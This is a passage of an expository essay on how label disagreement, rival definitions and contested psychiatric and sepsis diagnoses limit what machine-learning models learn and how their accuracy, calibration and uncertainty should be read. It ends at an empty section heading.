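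That value of *e* is correct if kappa compares a clinician with the truth. Suppose that the two classes are the same size and that errors are equally likely in both directions. The clinician then agrees with the truth in a share 1 − e of cases, chance agreement is ½, and κ = 1 − 2e. But kappas for psychiatric diagnoses normally compare two clinicians, both of whom make mistakes. If each errs independently with probability *e*, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and

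κ = 2[(1 − e)² + e²] − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

Now 1 − 2e equals √κ instead of κ, and the formula becomes

acc = √κ·acc₀ + (1 − √κ)/2.

If a model is really 90% accurate, its measured accuracy with the same κ of 0.28 is 71% instead of 61%. The table includes both results. Its middle row uses the lower of two kappas that Schnack and Kahn quote for DSM-5 diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

| Kappa | Wrong labels, if κ compares a clinician with the truth | Measured accuracy | Wrong labels, if κ compares two fallible clinicians | Measured accuracy |
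|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 36% | 61% | 24% | 71% |
| 0.46 | 27% | 68% | 16% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 82% | 5% | 86% |

With a kappa of 0.28, even a perfect model would score only 64% or 76%, depending on the formula. A model that scores higher on a large test set has probably learned to predict some of the clinicians' mistakes. Both formulas exclude this possibility by assuming that errors are random, although Schnack and Kahn acknowledge that experts may mislabel difficult cases more often. If clinicians regularly overlook depression in patients who complain only of pain, a model can learn to overlook it too without lowering its test score.

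Both formulas also assume that every patient has a correct diagnosis, since acc₀ means nothing otherwise. Two clinicians could follow rival definitions of depression and never misapply them. If each definition covers half the patients and the clinicians agree on 64% of them, kappa is (0.64 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.28. The formulas would put the share of wrong labels at 36% or 24%, even though both clinicians applied their own definitions correctly.

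### When one label covers two conditions

Clinicians can also agree perfectly on a label that covers two different conditions. Schnack and Kahn modelled this case to explain why large brain-scan studies of schizophrenia report lower accuracy than small ones.

In their model, a classifier turns each person's scan into a single score. The effect size *d* is the gap between the average scores of patients and controls, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If the scores in both groups form bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies a share Φ(*d*/2) of people correctly, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Thus 90% accuracy corresponds to a *d* of 2.56.

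Suppose the patients belong to two subgroups that share only a fraction *f* of the brain features that distinguish patients from controls. A classifier trained on one subgroup and tested on the other can use only the shared features, so its effect size *d* falls to *f* times the original. If *f* is 0.5, *d* falls from 2.56 to 1.28 and accuracy drops from 90% to 74%.

A classifier trained on both subgroups together does better. Its effect size is multiplied by √((1 + *f*)/2), which is 0.87 when *f* is 0.5, leaving a *d* of 2.22 and an accuracy of 87%. This factor comes from geometry. A linear classifier finds the direction, in the space of all brain features, that best separates patients from controls. If the best directions for the two subgroups lie at an angle θ, then *f* = cos θ. The pooled classifier's direction is halfway between them, at an angle of θ/2 to each, so its effect size is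 multiplied by cos(θ/2), which equals √((1 + cos θ)/2).

If the subgroups have nothing in common, *f* is 0. A classifier trained on one would then do no better than chance on the other, but the pooled classifier would still reach 82% accuracy. Good accuracy in a mixed sample is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis picks out a single condition. The drop in accuracy in a new sample is more informative, but it has other possible causes. Schnack and Kahn calculate that doubling the noise in the new scans would lower accuracy as much as an *f* of 0.5. Their formulas also apply only to linear classifiers. A more flexible model might learn both patterns separately and give either subgroup the same label with high accuracy. The pooled result would then reveal even less about whether the category is a single condition.

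### When annotators use rival definitions

Suppose half the annotators on a project follow rule A, under which any comment containing a slur is hateful, and half follow rule B, under which a comment is hateful only if its writer meant to demean someone. If *d* now stands for a definition and P(d) for the share of labels made under it, the probability of a label is

P(y | x) = Σ P(d) P(y | x, d),

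where the sum runs over all the definitions in use. (If annotators switch definitions depending on the item, P(d) has to become P(d | x).) A model trained on the pooled labels learns the left-hand side. It cannot recover the separate terms on the right unless the data contain something about which definition produced which label.

Two comments can have the same overall probability of being labeled "hateful" for different reasons. In the first, someone jokingly uses a slur for their own group. Annotators call it hateful 90% of the time under rule A and 10% of the time under rule B. The second contains a garbled word that could be an insulting slur or a typo, and annotators split evenly under either rule. Averaged equally over the two rules, the probability of "hateful" is 0.5 for both comments.

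The variance of the label separates these reasons. A label that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). The total is the average variance within each definition plus the variance of the probabilities between definitions:

Var(y | x) = Σ P(d) p_d(1 − p_d) + Σ P(d)(p_d − p̄)²,

where p_d is the probability under definition *d* and p̄ is the overall probability. For the joke, the variance within each definition is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16.

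| Comment | Rule A | Rule B | Overall | Variance within definitions | Variance between definitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke with a slur | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Unclear insult | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A model that outputs 0.5 for both comments has learned the labels correctly. More votes from randomly chosen annotators would not help tell the comments apart, because the votes would split evenly on both, but recording who gave each label might. If annotators stick to one rule, the same person's labels on two such jokes will match 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two unclear insults.

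The probability the model learns also depends on which annotators are hired. If 80% of them followed rule A, the model would learn 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the joke, and a majority vote would nearly always label it "hateful". If all of them followed rule A, the model would learn 0.9. The variance between definitions would then be zero, and the labels would contain no evidence of rule B.

### Sepsis: learning the definition itself

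Many medical datasets are of this last kind, with every label generated by the same rule. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, is a well-studied example from outside psychiatry. Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* that sepsis has no gold-standard test, so panels of experts have issued consensus definitions. Under the 2016 version, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors have confirmed or suspect an infection and the patient's organs are deteriorating. The usual threshold for deterioration is 2 points on the SOFA scale, which adds up scores for six organ systems. Researchers who apply the definition to hospital records usually infer a suspected infection from an order for antibiotics around the time of a blood culture.

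*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) reports that 21 of the 22 studies in a review of sepsis prediction labelled patients with rules like Sepsis-3. The models in those studies also took as inputs the measurements that the rules use. Hagmann and colleagues investigated what a model learns in this situation, using records from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. Their type of model fits a separate curve for each measurement and adds the results, which shows how much each measurement contributes.

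The first experiment used the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on bilirubin, a blood measurement, with cut-offs at 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 mg/dl. A model given bilirubin and four other measurements fitted the scores perfectly. Its curve for bilirubin rose in steps at those cut-offs, and its curves for the other four were flat. Without bilirubin, the model used the other measurements, but its fit fell from 100% to 26%, where 0% means no better than always predicting the average.

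For sepsis, "suspected infection" alone gave a fit of 98%, while five other measurements together, including the SOFA score, gave 6%. The SOFA score makes up half of the definition, but it contributed little because only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a score below the threshold of 2. The model had therefore learned a shortened version of Sepsis-3 that would fail in a ward with healthier patients.

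A neural network given 43 measurements behaved in much the same way. It predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy, but when Hagmann and colleagues replaced the bilirubin readings in the test data with the average value, it gave a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76%, about what it would get by always predicting 0. This was a harsh test, because the network had no way to tell that the readings were missing, but it does show that the network had learned almost nothing about the liver beyond the rule that generated the labels. The models in these experiments had to recognise a patient's current state. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem in forecasting, because a patient's measurements tend to resemble that patient's earlier ones, but they did not test this.

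A model that reproduced the Sepsis-3 definition perfectly would miss the same cases as the definition. Lindner and colleagues compared Sepsis-3 and its predecessor with the daily judgements of senior physicians in one intensive-care unit. Both definitions identified about 70% of the cases that the physicians called sepsis, but only about 55% when the task was to detect its onset. If the definition were right, reproducing it would do little harm, although a few lines of code could do the same job.

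In a subset of 126 patients, the physicians agreed almost perfectly on who had sepsis, scoring 0.94 on a measure similar to kappa, even without written criteria. But they all worked in one department and may have shared its habits. They also agreed only slightly on whether an infection was suspected, the part of Sepsis-3 on which the Mannheim model relied almost entirely.

Researchers who accept Sepsis-3 can still disagree about how to apply it, because the definition does not state when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three published readings of the onset time: when the organs deteriorate, when doctors first suspect infection, or whichever comes earlier. In one hospital database, the number of intensive-care stays counted as sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on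 the choices made. They trained three types of model on each reading and measured their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Changing the reading shifted the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for changing the model. The best model on the hardest reading scored 0.829, lower than the worst model on the easiest reading, which scored 0.844.

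Much of this gap came from the choice of patients. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of admission, which meant different people under each reading. With the same exclusions for all three readings, the worst model's score on the easiest reading fell from 0.844 to 0.795. Rankings of models from different studies can still mislead, since those studies will often differ in both the definition and the patients.

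Predicting measurements first and applying the definition afterwards would at least make the choice of definition visible. In *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*, Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024) trained models to forecast a patient's measurements over the next 24 hours and then applied Sepsis-3 to the forecasts. The same forecasts can be used with any other definition based on those measurements. The task is harder, because the model has to predict many irregularly recorded quantities instead of one label. The method also needs a definition that a computer can apply to measurements, which rarely exists for a category such as "morally wrong".

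### Calibration to labels and calibration to the truth

Calibration is a common check on whether to trust a model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items to which it gives a 70% chance of a label turn out to have that label. A model that has learned P(y | x) exactly will pass this test on new data labelled in the same way, whatever the labels mean. The model that gives 0.5 to the joke and to the unclear insult is perfectly calibrated, since annotators call half of such comments hateful. But the right figure for the joke is 0.9 if the website using the model has adopted rule A, and 0.1 if it has adopted rule B. A model of the solar temperament, the invented personality type based on odd-numbered birthdays, could also be perfectly calibrated.

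Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a widely used commercial model on 198,494 hospital visits. A software company designed the model, but Dutta and colleagues trained it on Sepsis-3 labels from about 250,000 earlier visits in the same health system. They scored it against Sepsis-3 and two other definitions: SEP-1, used by US hospitals for quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, used for public-health surveillance.

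| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model was best calibrated to the definition it was trained on, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small and its scores were not meant to be read directly as probabilities. The share of visits with sepsis is stronger evidence, because it varies by a factor of more than two across the three definitions, so no single set of probabilities could be well calibrated to all of them. The model also ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it had not been trained on, so one cannot tell from a high AUROC which definition a model has learned.

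Measuring calibration against majority labels can penalize a model for reflecting human disagreement. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used sentence pairs from natural language inference with 100 human votes each. It scored an ideal predictor, which gave the exact share of votes for every answer, against the majority label. The predictor's top answer was always correct, but its average confidence was well below 100% because people disagreed, so its calibration error was 0.25. An ordinary language model had an error of only 0.14. A standard correction reduced the language model's error to 0.03 but barely brought its predictions closer to the human votes, with the average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

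Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found a similar conflict in the GoEmotions data. The model whose predictions came closest to the raters' votes had a calibration error of 0.19 against the majority label, compared with 0.06 for a plain model trained on majority labels.

Baan and colleagues propose calling a model calibrated on an item if it gives each label the probability that a person would choose it. This is better than calibrating to a majority vote, but the target is still what people say. They also assume that all annotators draw their labels from the same probabilities, so their definition doesn't distinguish the joke from the unclear insult. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that any measure of uncertainty is calibrated to one quantity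 and may be irrelevant to a decision that depends on another.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness that would remain however much the model learned, as with a coin toss. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more data should reduce it. Doubt about a category's definition doesn't fit well into either part.

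One common way to estimate data uncertainty and model uncertainty is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points. The estimates use entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two categories, entropy ranges from 0 for certainty to 0.693 for an even split. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' average prediction, the data uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and the model uncertainty is the total minus the data uncertainty.

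With plenty of pooled labels, every copy will give the joke a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty and the copies' average uncertainty are both 0.693, so the model uncertainty is zero. The unclear insult gets the same figures, so the method treats a dispute between two rules like a coin toss. If each label recorded the rule behind it, the joke's 0.693 would divide into 0.325 that remains once the rule is known and 0.368 that disappears. If every annotator had followed rule A, all the copies would give the joke a probability of 0.9. The data uncertainty would be 0.325, the model uncertainty would again be zero, and rule B would not affect either number.

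*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model of analysis. A coin toss, for example, is more predictable to someone who knows its exact physical state. Similarly, the 0.368 is data uncertainty if the analysis leaves out definitions, but ignorance about a specific fact if it includes them.

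Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that more data of the same sort need not reduce a model's ignorance. In the proof, a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1. All the training examples come from a region where labels are coin flips unrelated to the switch, but the model must predict a label in another region, where the label equals the switch. More examples from the first region would reveal nothing about the answer, however many were added, while a single example from the second would settle it. The standard formula classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but it does not fit the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that shrinks with more training data.

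Young also showed that disagreement between copies of a model can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains, because the copies have all learned the same thing from the same uninformative data. Labels made under a single definition can have a similar effect, since adding more of them never shows how a rival definition would classify the same examples. The comparison is limited because one observation reveals the real setting of Young's switch, whereas a few labels made under rule B would show how that rule classifies the joke but not which rule is the better account of hatefulness.

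*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the choice of framework as a third kind of uncertainty, which no analysis inside the framework can detect. It also argues that no formal method could capture this uncertainty, because the method would itself be another framework. That seems too strong when the rival frameworks are known. Given rules A and B, anyone can calculate how far apart they are on a particular comment (0.16 for the joke). The argument is stronger against attempts to cover every possible definition. The sum over definitions includes only those that somebody has written down, and the weights P(d) record how many annotators used each one, not how likely it is to be right.

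## The dispute over whether psychiatric diagnoses name real disorders

Most psychiatric labels in training data come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Clinicians often disagree about which patients have a given disorder, and researchers disagree about whether many of the disorders exist as the manual defines them. Better interviewing can help clinicians agree on a diagnosis, but it can't settle whether the disorder exists as defined.

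### How a checklist becomes a diagnosis

Before 1980, a diagnosis could depend on where the patient lived. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a 1970 study that compared hospital admissions in New York and London. London psychiatrists would have given a diagnosis of manic-depressive illness to many of the people whom New York hospitals recorded as having schizophrenia. In 1980, the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III) replaced psychoanalytic descriptions with explicit lists of symptoms, and was deliberately neutral about what causes a disorder.

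*Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) lists the nine symptoms in the current checklist for major depression: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, restless or slowed movement, fatigue, worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A diagnosis requires at least five, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment.

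A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine, but 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, so 227 combinations qualify. Three of the symptoms (changes in weight, sleep and movement) can also take opposite forms, such as sleeping too little or too much. Counting each form separately raises the total to 945, close to the "roughly 1,000" that Fried and Nesse give.

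Two patients diagnosed with major depression may share no symptoms. One might have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, fatigue and guilt. The other might have lost all interest in life, sleep twelve hours a day, move slowly, struggle to concentrate and think about suicide. Because the diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria, any two patients must share at least one. These two share only the sleep criterion, which one meets by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much.

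Real patients vary almost as much as the arithmetic allows. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study that found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 people with major depression. The most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of them. (A total above 945 is possible if one patient can report both forms of a symptom, such as restlessness on some days and slowness on others.)

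Little evidence supports the threshold of five symptoms. Aftab (2026), in *The Future DSM*, quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, as saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." A threshold of six would exclude 105 of the 227 symptom combinations, though not necessarily the same proportion of patients.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how often two clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the trials, in which 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients at 11 sites. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses. Each clinician interviewed the patient in the usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of the DSM-5 criteria.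 The two interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, which left little time for anyone to recover or fall ill.

The clinicians interviewed each patient separately because a shared interview hides much of the disagreement. Two clinicians who watch the same video hear the same answers, so they can differ only in how they interpret them. When they interview separately, they may ask different questions, and the patient may mention different things. Separate interviews lower kappa, but they are closer to what happens when a patient seeks a second opinion.

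*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results, including these for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
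| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.20 |

Clinicians agreed well on bipolar I disorder at the Mayo Clinic but poorly in San Antonio, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap, so the combined figure of 0.56 does not represent either site. Both PTSD sites included a veterans' hospital, and more than 40% of their patients had the disorder, so the PTSD result may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

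These kappas imply how often a second clinician will confirm a diagnosis. If a share *P* of patients have the diagnosis, the chance is κ + P(1 − κ) for a patient whom the first clinician gave the diagnosis, and P(1 − κ) for a patient whom the first clinician did not. In Houston, where kappa for depression was 0.25 and *P* was 0.36, the chances were 52% and 27%. For PTSD at the same site they were 82% and 13%. A first diagnosis was therefore a good guide to the next clinician's conclusion for PTSD but a weak one for depression. By the formulas given earlier, a kappa as low as 0.28 would also make an accurate model look much worse than it is.

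### The organisers' defence

The organisers expected lower kappas than in earlier trials. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and often videotaped interviews, whereas the new trials took patients as they came, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms. William Narrow, a research director at the American Psychiatric Association, told Psychiatric News that the design reduced features that would "artificially increase reliability". The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain its low kappa. The change in design is a fair defence of the new trials, but it also implies that the earlier, higher figures overstated how well clinicians agree in practice.

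The organisers called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". On this scale, 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough results had good or very good kappas. Psychiatric researchers had commonly treated any kappa below 0.40 as poor. Major depression did badly by both standards.

They also blamed comorbidity, meaning that one patient meets the criteria for several disorders. Suppose a veteran has symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician might record all four diagnoses, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two clinicians would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, which matches the pattern in Houston. But clinicians who asked different questions could have produced the same pattern.

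If the organisers are right, some of the disagreement is over the rule for when one diagnosis should absorb another. In DSM-III, a more severe disorder, such as schizophrenia, took precedence over a milder one. Later editions dropped much of this hierarchy, and recorded comorbidity rose sharply. The number of disorders a patient is diagnosed with therefore depends partly on the edition of the manual.

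Comorbidity may not fully explain the disagreement between diagnoses. Of 57 Houston patients whom their own clinic had listed as currently depressed, only 28 received that diagnosis from either of the trial's clinicians. Some may have improved in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that half did.

### Structured interviews and the limits of reliability

Diagnoses agree better when every interviewer asks the same questions. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, tested an interview in which a computer supplies the questions and applies the DSM-5 criteria to the answers. Trained interviewers saw 60 people twice, on average nine days apart. Seventeen people met the criteria for major depression both times, 37 met them neither time, and six met them only once, which gives a kappa of 0.77.

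For PTSD, kappa was 0.90, but only six people met the criteria in at least one interview, and five of them did so in both. If one of those five had not met the criteria in the second interview, kappa would have been 0.78. A month later, Hoyer and colleagues corrected the article's text to match its table of results. The correction changed kappa from 0.30 to 0.29 for social anxiety disorder and from 0.81 to 0.85 for any disorder, and left the values for depression and PTSD unchanged.

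The style of interview is only part of the reason for the gap between 0.77 and 0.28 for depression. Hoyer and colleagues asked about disorders at any time in a person's life, and more than half of their volunteers were university students. The field trials assessed the current problems of psychiatric patients, who are probably harder to classify.

A kappa of 0.77 does not show that major depression is one illness, either. A structured interview ensures that everyone is asked about sleep, but it does not test whether sleep problems belong on the symptom list or whether five symptoms is the right threshold. The field trials' organisers give the example of fever, which clinicians can measure reliably although it does not identify a single disease.

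### What counts as evidence of validity

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to check whether a diagnosis is valid. As Surís and colleagues describe it, researchers define the symptoms, separate the disorder from similar ones, look for it in patients' families, run laboratory tests, and follow patients to see whether the diagnosis lasts and how the illness develops. Psychiatrists call each line of evidence a validator. The more validators agree, the stronger the case that patients with the diagnosis share something besides their symptoms.

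*Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* (Zautra, 2024) lists the 11 validators that the DSM now uses. The manual gives priority to six: whether the disorder runs in families, biological markers, the kind or degree of impairment, the stability of the diagnosis, the course of the illness, and the response to treatment. These can conflict. For example, a disorder might run in families but respond to the same drugs as several others. Aftab points out in the essay *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* that there is no standard method for weighing one result against the other.

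### The case against the categories

Critics argue first that the disorders are not separate. If depression and anxiety were distinct illnesses, many people should have one or the other and relatively few should have an even mixture. Aftab writes that researchers often fail to find this pattern. The field trials' organisers cite a study in ordinary medical practices which found that mixtures of depression, anxiety and physical complaints were more common than any of them alone. In *DSM-5* (2013), a collection of views by Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues, the child psychiatrist Michael Rutter complained that the new edition of the manual ignored the growing evidence of overlap.

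Symptoms of the same disorder can also have different causes. Fried and Nesse cite a study of 14 depressive symptoms in which heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences explain, ranged from 0% to 35%. People who had been through a romantic breakup mainly reported low mood and guilt, while those under chronic stress reported fatigue and sleeping too much. One symptom can also cause others. Insomnia causes fatigue, poor concentration and low mood, so poor sleep alone may produce most of the symptoms needed for a diagnosis of depression.

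This is good evidence that depression is not a single disease with nine interchangeable signs. It is weaker evidence that depression is several diseases, because a review of 34 statistical analyses, cited by Fried and Nesse, found no convincing subtypes.

Finally, a diagnosis often gives little indication of which treatment will work. Aftab notes that most psychiatric drugs and psychotherapies help with many different disorders. In depression, part of the problem may be how trials measure improvement. Researchers usually add up the severity of all the symptoms, but Fried and Nesse point out that some of these, such as insomnia, fatigue and weight change, are also common side effects of antidepressants. A drug could therefore improve a patient's mood but disturb their sleep, leaving the total score almost unchanged.

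### The case for the categories

In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Pies and Ruffalo accept that clinicians often disagree about major depression and that most DSM disorders have no specific biological marker, but they deny that this makes the disorders unreal. No laboratory test can detect migraine either, and neurologists do not conclude that migraine is only a name for a headache. Pies and Ruffalo borrow the idea of a "practical kind" from the psychologist Peter Zachar. A practical kind is a stable pattern that people can identify more or less reliably and that is worth identifying. It differs from a natural kind such as gold, which has an inner structure that makes it gold.

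A pattern of this sort can have clear typical cases and vague edges, and clinicians seem to think of depression this way. Fried and Nesse describe a study by Kim and Ahn, who found that clinicians regard symptoms that trigger many others as more typical of depression and are more likely to diagnose it when those symptoms are present. This supports the idea of depression as a prototype but not the checklist, which counts almost all symptoms equally.

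Pies and Ruffalo rely mainly on prediction. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, predicted how patients were doing 13 years later. Charles Nemeroff and Daniel Weinberger, in the 2013 collection, point to treatments that work for some of the manual's diagnoses and not others. Lithium works very well for many people with bipolar disorder but is not an effective treatment for psychosis. Clozapine is especially effective for schizophrenia but does not work for autism or PTSD. These examples show that some of the distinctions matter a great deal, but they come from a few severe disorders and give little support to the boundary between major depression and generalised anxiety.

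The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aftab explains that critics who call a diagnosis invalid generally mean that it does not correspond to a distinct disease mechanism, not that it predicts nothing. Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that people diagnosed with major depression are suffering. The dispute is over whether they all have the same condition and where its boundaries lie.

### Three alternatives to the categories

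Three research programmes have tried to do without the DSM's categories. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) replaces the DSM's yes-or-no diagnoses with scores on a set of dimensions. Its researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that uses a small number of dimensions to explain why certain symptoms tend to occur together. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so HiTOP places both under a broad dimension called "internalizing". Narrower dimensions sit below it, and some versions put a single general factor at the top.

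The network approach drops the assumption that an underlying disorder causes the symptoms. Suppose a man loses his job and starts to sleep badly. He becomes tired, makes mistakes, feels worthless and lies awake worrying about it. On this account, the depression is the loop of symptoms sustaining one another, so it can continue after he finds a new job. Researchers draw the symptoms as points and their effects on one another as lines, and test whether a proposed network behaves as predicted.

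The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health launched in 2009, start from biology. Researchers study basic systems of the brain and behaviour, such as reward learning, in people with any diagnosis or none. The aim is a new classification once these systems are better understood. Nemeroff and Weinberger doubted this would work. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people with psychosis can show similar abnormalities in the frontal lobes, but stimulants help the first group and make psychosis worse. A classification based on that brain measurement alone would put both groups in the same category.

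Zautra argues that these programmes cannot settle which classification is best, because each has its own idea of what validity is.

| Framework | Standard of validity | Verdict on DSM diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | Predicts the course of illness and response to treatment | Many are valid, even without biological markers |
| HiTOP | Fits the way symptoms vary together | Invalid, because they mix several dimensions |
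| Network approach | Survives tests of a causal theory | Not testable in the required way |
| RDoC | Has a known biological basis | Invalid, because biology does not support them |

Evidence that persuades one group can therefore fail to persuade another. When critics of HiTOP complained that it was not built to test theories, its supporters replied that its dimensions fit the data and are clearly distinct from one another, and both claims could be true. Zautra recommends that psychiatry abandon a single concept of validity, state each framework's standard explicitly, and compare the frameworks by how useful they are to patients and clinicians.

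The standards may be closer than this suggests. Zautra also observes that HiTOP and RDoC both return to some of Robins and Guze's validators, such as prognosis and response to treatment. If a HiTOP score predicted who would recover on a given drug much better than a DSM diagnosis did, supporters of the DSM would have trouble dismissing the result. But it would not show whether depression is a dimension, a set of symptoms that sustain one another, or a disturbance in the brain.

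### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association has begun to plan a very different manual. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), its announcement of 28 January, introduced five papers from a committee under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. They suggest changing the name to *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and dividing each assessment into four domains:

- **Context:** the patient's circumstances, development, physical illnesses, daily functioning and quality of life.
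- **Biology:** brain scans, genetics, blood tests and other measurements, once there is good enough evidence for them.
- **Diagnosis:** either a broad category, such as psychosis, or a specific disorder, with a rating of severity.
- **Features that cut across diagnoses:** problems such as anxiety that occur in many disorders.

The plan keeps categories but adds dimensions to them. According to Aftab's summary of the papers, the committee accepts that many symptoms lie on a spectrum but argues that clinicians still have to choose among a limited set of treatments. Aftab thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped. Rating depression from mild to severe turns a yes-or-no answer into a scale, but it doesn't show that the symptoms on the scale measure one thing, or that they measure something different from anxiety, both of which HiTOP tries to establish.

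The biological domain would start out nearly empty, because Alzheimer's disease is the only recent case in which a marker has proved accurate enough for routine diagnosis. One candidate is C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that is raised in about 27% of people with depression. These patients seem to respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the usual first choice. Another candidate is a score that adds up thousands of genetic variants. People whose schizophrenia scores are in the top tenth have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis, but the illness affects roughly one person in a hundred, so only about two in a hundred of these high scorers would have it.

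Ghaemi and Ruffalo (2026) object in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* that none of this addresses whether the diagnoses are real. They say that researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses and that DSM-III expanded the list to 292. They call the other 278 invalid and say that later editions never checked them. Ruffalo, who also co-wrote the defence of psychiatric diagnosis, would rank disorders by the strength of their evidence. Ghaemi would start again with criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. They also raise the possibility of abolishing the DSM.

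Pies and Ruffalo reach their figure of 278 by counting every diagnosis that lacked proof in 1980 as false, but a lack of proof does not make a diagnosis false. PTSD entered the manual that year, and they themselves cite it as a disorder for which the evidence came later. Their remedy also depends on everyone accepting the same four validators, which supporters of HiTOP and the network approach do not. Their narrower complaint, that the manual does not show how much evidence each diagnosis has, is harder to answer. Aftab, who is more sympathetic to the roadmap, also wants the manual to show this, because it currently presents schizophrenia in the same way as disorders with far less support.

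Ghaemi reports that the committee's leaders gave these concerns little weight when he raised them. The committee partly answers his concerns in its papers, where it grants that DSM disorders are not natural kinds but argues that clinicians need diagnostic tools now, before anyone knows where the true boundaries lie. That need justifies continuing to use uncertain categories, but it does not justify leaving the uncertainty out of the manual.

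The committee wants to replace occasional large revisions with an online manual that changes as evidence arrives. This was still a plan in July 2026, when Ghaemi and Ruffalo published their criticism. If it succeeds, two patients with the same symptoms could receive different labels a few months apart, and a dataset would have to record which version of the manual each clinician used.

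## What models trained on psychiatric diagnoses learn

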